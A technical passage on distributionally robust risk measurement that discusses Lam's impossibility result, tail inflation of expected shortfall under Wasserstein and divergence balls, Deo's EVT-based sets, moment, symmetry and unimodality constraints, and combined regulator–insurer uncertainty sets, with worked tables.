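A valid bound on the risk does not improve the decision. Henry Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proves that in large samples no other use of the same data can in general improve on minimising the sample risk. He judges each method by the gap between the true risk of its decision and the lowest possible risk. To first order, anyone who dislikes large gaps and uncertain gaps prefers the gap from minimising the sample risk. The theorem covers distributionally robust optimisation, regularisation and Bayesian methods, provided the problem is smooth.

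Near the best decision $a^*$, the expected loss of a decision $a$ exceeds the minimum by about $\tfrac12(a-a^*)^\top H(a-a^*)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss. The sample decision misses $a^*$ by a random error of order $N^{-1/2}$ whose mean is zero to first order. By Bartl and colleagues' formula for the robust decision, a radius proportional to $N^{-1/2}$ adds a nonrandom shift $b/\sqrt N$ to this error, which increases the expected excess loss by $b^\top Hb/(2N)$. If the radius shrinks faster than $N^{-1/2}$, the robust and sample decisions agree to first order, and if it shrinks more slowly, the shift dominates the random error.

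In the example with 100 assets, suppose the investor starts with the best radius for 100 observations and reduces it in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$. At 10,000 observations her radius is about 0.07, and her expected gap is 0.0068, compared with 0.0050 if she trusts the sample. Even the best radius reduces the gap by only 1 per cent.

With 100 observations, though, the best radius halves the expected gap, from 0.50 to 0.25. Lam's theorem assumes that the number of factors stays fixed as the data grow, whereas here there are as many assets as observations. In the hedging networks of He and colleagues, adversarial training likewise helped a lot with few training paths and not at all with many. Lam's theorem also requires smoothness, which excludes problems like Gao and Kleywegt's on-off system, where the sample policy fails no matter how large the sample is.

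Lam measures the gap in expected loss, but a decision maker may care about something else, such as variance. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, study divergence sets and find that a little robustness substantially reduces the variance of the out-of-sample reward, with a much smaller reduction in its mean.

Another reply is that Lam assumes the future follows the distribution that produced the data. If the distribution can shift by up to $\delta$, then by the triangle inequality a radius of $\delta$ plus the sampling error is enough to contain the future distribution. This radius does not shrink to zero as the data accumulate, and the sample decision no longer converges to the right one. But the data can't reveal $\delta$ unless they include earlier shifts, and not every shift is harmful. In the coin game of Neufeld and Sester,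 the ordinary policy beat the robust one on some biased coins inside the ball.

### How the penalty grows in the tail

The ball adds $\varepsilon(1-\alpha)^{-1/p}$ to ES whatever the reference distribution, and this amount grows as a power of $1/(1-\alpha)$. The table compares it, for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with the ES of a normal distribution and a rescaled Pareto with tail index 3, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

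| Level $\alpha$ | Normal ES | Pareto ES | Added at $p=2$ | Added at $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.06 | 2.97 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 2.67 | 6.31 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 3.37 | 15.6 | 3.16 | 100 |
| 0.9999 | 3.96 | 35.6 | 10.0 | 1,000 |

At level 0.999 and $p=2$, the ball almost doubles the ES of the normal model but adds only a fifth to that of the Pareto model, which has a heavier tail.

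Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, uses extreme value theory (EVT), the study of rare large outcomes, to generalise this critique. If the probability of a loss above $x$ falls roughly like $x^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma>p$, the ratio of the logarithm of the worst-case ES to that of the nominal ES approaches $\gamma/p$ as the level approaches 1. For normal, exponential and similar tails, this ratio grows without limit. Both results also hold for many other risk measures that depend only on the tail.

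The worst-case distribution has no heavier tail than the reference. For $p>1$, its tail is the reference tail shifted up by a constant that depends on $\alpha$. No single distribution in the ball is worst at every level, because the shift at rank $u$ would have to be proportional to $(1-u)^{-1/p}$, whose $p$-th power has an infinite integral. Robust ES values reported at several levels therefore come from scenarios that can't all occur together.

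Whether the growth is excessive depends on the reference. The sampling error of ES is roughly proportional to $(N(1-\alpha))^{-1/2}$, apart from a factor for the spread of losses within the tail. At $p=2$ the penalty grows at a similar rate as $\alpha$ rises, which seems reasonable if the reference is a sample. This growth is harder to defend if the reference is a fitted model whose tail the decision maker has good reason to trust. She could shrink the radius as the level rises, but Deo objects that the right adjustment depends on the tail.

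Divergence sets have a related problem. For the $\chi^2$ divergence, Deo shows that the worst-case ES eventually grows like the square of the nominal ES if the reference has a power-law tail with index above 2. The worst-case ES is eventually $\sqrt2$ times the nominal ES for a normal reference and twice the nominal ES for an exponential one. With relative entropy, the worst-case ES is infinite for every power-law tail.

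### Deo's alternative

Deo proposes a set built to keep the growth of the tail:

1. Choose a moderate level, such as 0.9, beyond which there are still enough observations to study the tail.
2. Keep the sample below that level. Above it, estimate how fast the tail falls and replace the observations by a smooth tail that falls at that rate.
3. Put a divergence ball around the result, with the function $\phi(x)=e^{x-1}-x$ applied to the ratio of the two densities.

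This function grows so fast that the ball excludes distributions with substantially heavier tails. For light tails, the ratio of the worst-case ES to the true ES tends to 1 as the level rises. For power-law tails, only the ratio of the logarithms of these two values tends to 1, so the worst-case ES may still be wrong by a constant factor.

The light-tailed result also means that the relative safety margin disappears at extreme levels. This is welcome if the estimated tail is right, but if the decision maker mainly worries that the true tail is heavier, the set excludes the distributions she wants to guard against. The theory also does not cover some common models, including the lognormal.

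In one comparison where the true distribution was heavy-tailed, Deo's worst-case expected shortfall (ES) at level 0.99 was 1.1 times the true value. The worst case was 1.9 times the true value for a $\chi^2$ ball around the same reference, and 0.3 times for one around a fitted normal distribution. With 500 observations and 100 repetitions, Deo's worst case exceeded the true ES more than 95 per cent of the time for both heavy and light tails.

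A simulation with contaminated heavy-tailed data compares Deo's set with a Wasserstein ball of order 1 around the sample. The worst-case ES over Deo's set was above the true ES in 87 to 93 per cent of the runs, while the worst case over the ball was above it in only 60 to 70 per cent. The Wasserstein values were also smaller, so the ball was not cautious enough in this test. When a sample misses the extremes, its ES can fall short of the true ES by more than the penalty adds.

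The tests on real data use the ES of the full dataset as the benchmark. For Danish fire insurance claims from 1980 to 1990, Deo's worst case at level 0.97 was above the benchmark and below the $\chi^2$ ball's worst case in 26 of 30 windows. Successive windows share 140 of their 200 claims, so the 30 results are far from independent. For a loss built from US industry returns, the windows don't overlap, and Deo's worst case was above the benchmark in 27 of 30. In those 27, it was 30 to 50 per cent less conservative than the $\chi^2$ ball's.

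Deo also uses the worst case to decide how often to rebalance an option hedge. More frequent trading tracks the option more closely but costs more. In both settings he tried, the frequency with the lowest worst-case ES had a true ES within 10 per cent of the best possible.

### Fixing the mean and variance

Other remedies keep the Wasserstein ball and remove implausible distributions from it. Bernard and colleagues fix the mean and variance, as do Coache and Jaimungal. The adversary can then no longer move the whole distribution up, and can raise the tail only by lowering other losses and bringing them closer together.

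Suppose the reference already has the prescribed mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The distance then depends only on the correlation $c$ between the two quantile functions, since $W_2^2=2\sigma^2(1-c)$. For ES, the best the adversary can do with $c=1-\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)$ is

$$\mu+c\,(\mathrm{ES}_\alpha-\mu)+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\alpha}{1-\alpha}-(\mathrm{ES}_\alpha-\mu)^2}\,,$$

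until this reaches its maximum, $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. From there on a larger ball makes no difference.

For the normal reference with a radius of 0.1, fixing the moments reduces the amount added to ES from 0.45 to 0.37 at level 0.95, but only from 3.16 to 3.12 at level 0.999. Moving a tiny part of the distribution hardly changes the mean or variance, so the adversary can easily compensate elsewhere. With the moments fixed, the maximum still grows like $(1-\alpha)^{-1/2}$, so fixing them does little to limit inflation in the far tail. The eight insurance models also differ widely in the far tail, despite sharing a mean and variance. Their 95 per cent quantiles all lie between 18.1 and 18.8, but their 99.9 per cent quantiles range from 24.0 to 44.3.

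The moments are also uncertain themselves. With 250 observations from a Student $t$ distribution with five degrees of freedom, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation is about 9 per cent. A Wasserstein ball already limits the moments, because every distribution in it satisfies

$$(\mu-\mu_G)^2+(\sigma-\sigma_G)^2\le\varepsilon^2,$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ belong to the reference. A radius of a tenth of a standard deviation keeps the standard deviation within 10 per cent, about as precisely as those data can determine it. Fixing it exactly claims knowledge that the sample doesn't provide. Bernard and colleagues extend their results to uncertain moments, which gives a worst case between the fixed-moment value and that of the full ball.

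In the lognormal simulations of Liu, Zhang and Zuo, the procedure for choosing the radius failed in 21 per cent of datasets with 1,000 observations, even though the prescribed moments were correct. In those datasets, the ES of the left-out observations exceeded the maximum that the moments allow so often that no radius could meet the 95 per cent target.

For portfolios, *Robust distortion risk metrics with Wasserstein and Unimodal Constraints* fixes the means and covariances of the assets and reduces the problem to a single loss with radius $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. The reduction is exact because the paper's set includes every loss distribution that can be produced both by a vector of asset losses with those means and covariances and by a possibly different vector whose distribution lies in the ball. Requiring the same vector to meet both conditions usually gives a smaller set, because moving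 the asset losses in the direction of $w$ changes their covariances.

### Symmetry and unimodality

If the distribution must be symmetric, the adversary can't raise the upper tail without lowering the lower tail by the same amount, so half of her squared movement goes to outcomes that don't affect ES. In the formula above, $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ becomes $1/(2(1-\alpha))$. The amount added to the normal ES falls from 0.37 to 0.23 at level 0.95, and from 3.12 to 2.19 at level 0.999.

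A distribution is unimodal if its density rises to a single peak and then falls. Its quantile function is continuous, concave up to some rank and convex after it. Requiring unimodality therefore rules out the gap that the adversary opens at VaR and the atoms that isotonic projection creates. The worst-case quantile function is then a projection onto functions of this shape. For the mean distance from the median, the weight is $-1$ below the median and 1 above it. With only the mean and variance fixed, the worst case is a two-point distribution with risk $\sigma$. If the quantile function must also change from concave to convex at the median, *Robust distortion risk metrics with Wasserstein and Unimodal Constraints* shows that the weight projects to the straight line $3(u-\tfrac12)$. The worst case is then a uniform distribution with risk $0.87\sigma$.

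Requiring unimodality reduces the penalty more for VaR than for ES, because VaR's unconstrained worst case depends on a jump that unimodality forbids. Far in the tail, where the penalty is much larger than the reference, the adversary's shift has to be nearly convex. The most damaging such shift is zero up to some rank and linear after it. For ES at $p=2$, the linear part starts at rank $1-1.5(1-\alpha)$, and the constraint reduces the penalty by 6 per cent. For VaR at $p=2$, the linear part starts at rank $1-3(1-\alpha)$, and the constraint reduces the penalty by a third.

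The experiments are consistent with this calculation. With 1,000 observations from symmetric, unimodal distributions, Liu, Zhang and Zuo find that requiring symmetry lowers the worst-case ES by 7 to 10 per cent on average, and that adding unimodality lowers it by less than 1 per cent more. For the insurance portfolio, Liu, Vanduffel and Bernard find that requiring unimodality narrows the range between the best and worst VaR by 27 to 31 per cent. The table gives their upper bounds on VaR.

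| Level | Reference | Ball | Ball, unimodal | Mean and variance | Mean and variance, unimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 16.29 | 22.33 | 19.65 | 23.42 | 18.72 |
| 0.95 | 18.75 | 26.66 | 23.30 | 28.99 | 22.63 |
| 0.99 | 24.79 | 40.12 | 34.11 | 51.92 | 38.14 |
| 0.995 | 27.60 | 48.26 | 40.39 | 68.97 | 49.56 |

At high levels the ball is more informative than the moments, but at 0.90 and 0.95 the unimodal moment bound is slightly lower. The rank at which the quantile function changes from concave to convex hardly matters, since the upper bounds were the same for every rank tried between 0.29 and 0.48.

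A wrong shape assumption is dangerous, but it can often be detected because the ball contains no distribution with the assumed shape. Liu, Zhang and Zuo simulated data from a symmetric distribution with two peaks. At the calibrated radius, they found a symmetric, unimodal distribution in the ball for only 1.6 per cent of the datasets. For lognormal data, the ball contained a symmetric distribution in 1.2 per cent of cases, and the worst-case ES did not exceed the true ES in any of them. An empty set is a useful warning, as long as the decision maker doesn't respond by enlarging the ball until it contains a distribution with the assumed shape.

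### A prescribed tail stress

Gao and colleagues add a floor on ES to the ball, which forces the adversary to include a bad tail. A ceiling on ES instead limits how bad the tail can be, and suits a decision maker who has outside evidence about that limit. In the five-loss example with $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, suppose the adversary maximises the mean but ES at level 0.6 may not exceed 3.5. The adversary then raises the top two losses by 0.25 and the other three by 0.61, for a mean of 2.37, compared with 2.40 without the ceiling.

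The ceiling has a negative multiplier, so the worst-case shift steps down at rank 0.6. If the step is larger than the gap between the losses at that rank, the solution needs an isotonic projection even though the risk measure is the mean.

### Charging differently for upward and downward errors

In the insurance study, the bound on VaR at level 0.995 is 40.39, far above the 30.79 given by the most severe of the eight models. The radius is set by the Weibull distribution, which has a much lighter tail than the reference. Raising a loss adds as much to the Wasserstein distance as lowering it by the same amount, so a ball large enough to include the Weibull also includes distributions with tails that are heavier than the reference by a similar amount.

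A Bregman–Wasserstein divergence can charge differently. It replaces the squared distance between two losses by

$$B_\phi(z,g)=\phi(z)-\phi(g)-\phi'(g)(z-g),$$

where $\phi$ is strictly convex, $g$ is the reference loss and $z$ the new one. With $\phi(x)=x^2$ this is the squared distance again. The cheapest plan still pairs equal ranks, so the problem remains one about quantile functions. Under suitable conditions, Liu, Vanduffel and Bernard prove that the worst case is

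$$(F^*)^{-1}=(\phi')^{-1}\Big(\big(\phi'(G^{-1})+\psi/\lambda\big)^{\uparrow}\Big).$$

The adversary converts losses to the scale $\phi'$, makes the usual shift and projection there, and converts back.

For $\phi(x)=-\log x$, the cost is $z/g-1-\log(z/g)$, which is half the gamma deviance. The cost is 0.193 for a loss set 50 per cent too low and 0.095 for one set 50 per cent too high, so a ball around a heavy-tailed model excludes models that understate its losses. The comparison reverses for equal ratios, since the cost is 0.307 for doubling a loss and 0.193 for halving it.

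This divergence still allows tail inflation. If the reference losses are unbounded, the worst-case ES is infinite at every radius. With a budget of $c$, the adversary can multiply the largest fraction $\delta$ of losses by about $c/\delta$. This raises ES by at least about $c/(1-\alpha)$ times the $1-\delta$ quantile of the losses, which grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks.

A function that grows quickly has the opposite effect. Take $\phi(x)=e^x$ and a sure loss of 0 as the reference, with a budget that matches a Wasserstein radius of 0.1 for small moves. The worst-case ES is 0.42 at level 0.95, 2.09 at 0.999 and 4.01 at 0.9999, compared with 0.45, 3.16 and 10 for the Wasserstein ball of order 2. With this $\phi$, the worst-case ES eventually grows like the logarithm of $1/(1-\alpha)$, as the ES of an exponential distribution does. The decision maker can choose $\phi$ to suit the tail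 she considers plausible, but she must then defend that choice as well as the radius.

### Models that two parties accept

An insurer and its regulator may trust different models. Each can draw a ball around its own model, and the intersection contains the distributions that both accept. The balls overlap only if their radii add up to at least the distance between the two reference distributions. If both use the Wasserstein distance of order 2, the worst-case quantile function is the isotonic projection of a weighted average of the two reference quantile functions plus a multiple of $\psi$. For VaR with a common reference but different divergences, the bound over the intersection is the lowest of the separate bounds.

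In the insurance study, the regulator defines its ball using the gamma deviance around a heavy-tailed inverse Weibull distribution. The company defines its ball using the Wasserstein distance around a gamma distribution that fits the data well. Each makes its ball just large enough to contain the models it finds plausible. They agree to use the distribution with the highest RVaR between levels 0.99 and 0.9999 among those in both balls. The capital requirement is the VaR at level 0.995 under that distribution. The last row of the table gives the bounds for a single Wasserstein ball around the study's reference model that is large enough to contain all eight models.

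| Distribution or set | RVaR, 0.99 to 0.9999 | VaR at 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's model | 25.05 | 24.47 |
| Regulator's centre | 33.39 | 30.79 |
| Agreed model | 30.11 | 29.54 |
| Range over both balls | 20.76 to 30.11 | 18.92 to 33.52 |
| Range over one central ball | 18.87 to 40.79 | 16.51 to 48.26 |

The intersection more than halves both ranges. The true range for VaR may be even narrower, because Liu, Vanduffel and Bernard calculate only outer bounds for it. The company's capital requirement is 21 per cent higher than under its own model and slightly below the regulator's figure.

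The agreed model follows the company's in the body of the distribution, jumps upwards at rank 0.99, and is flat around 0.9999. The jump and the flat stretch come from the levels in the chosen RVaR, not from evidence about claims, and the capital requirement at 0.995 lies just above the jump. The overlap is also fragile, because only one of the eight models, the lognormal, lies in both balls. It is on the edge of the regulator's ball because it determined that ball's radius. If the regulator had left it off the list, none of the eight would have been acceptable to both.
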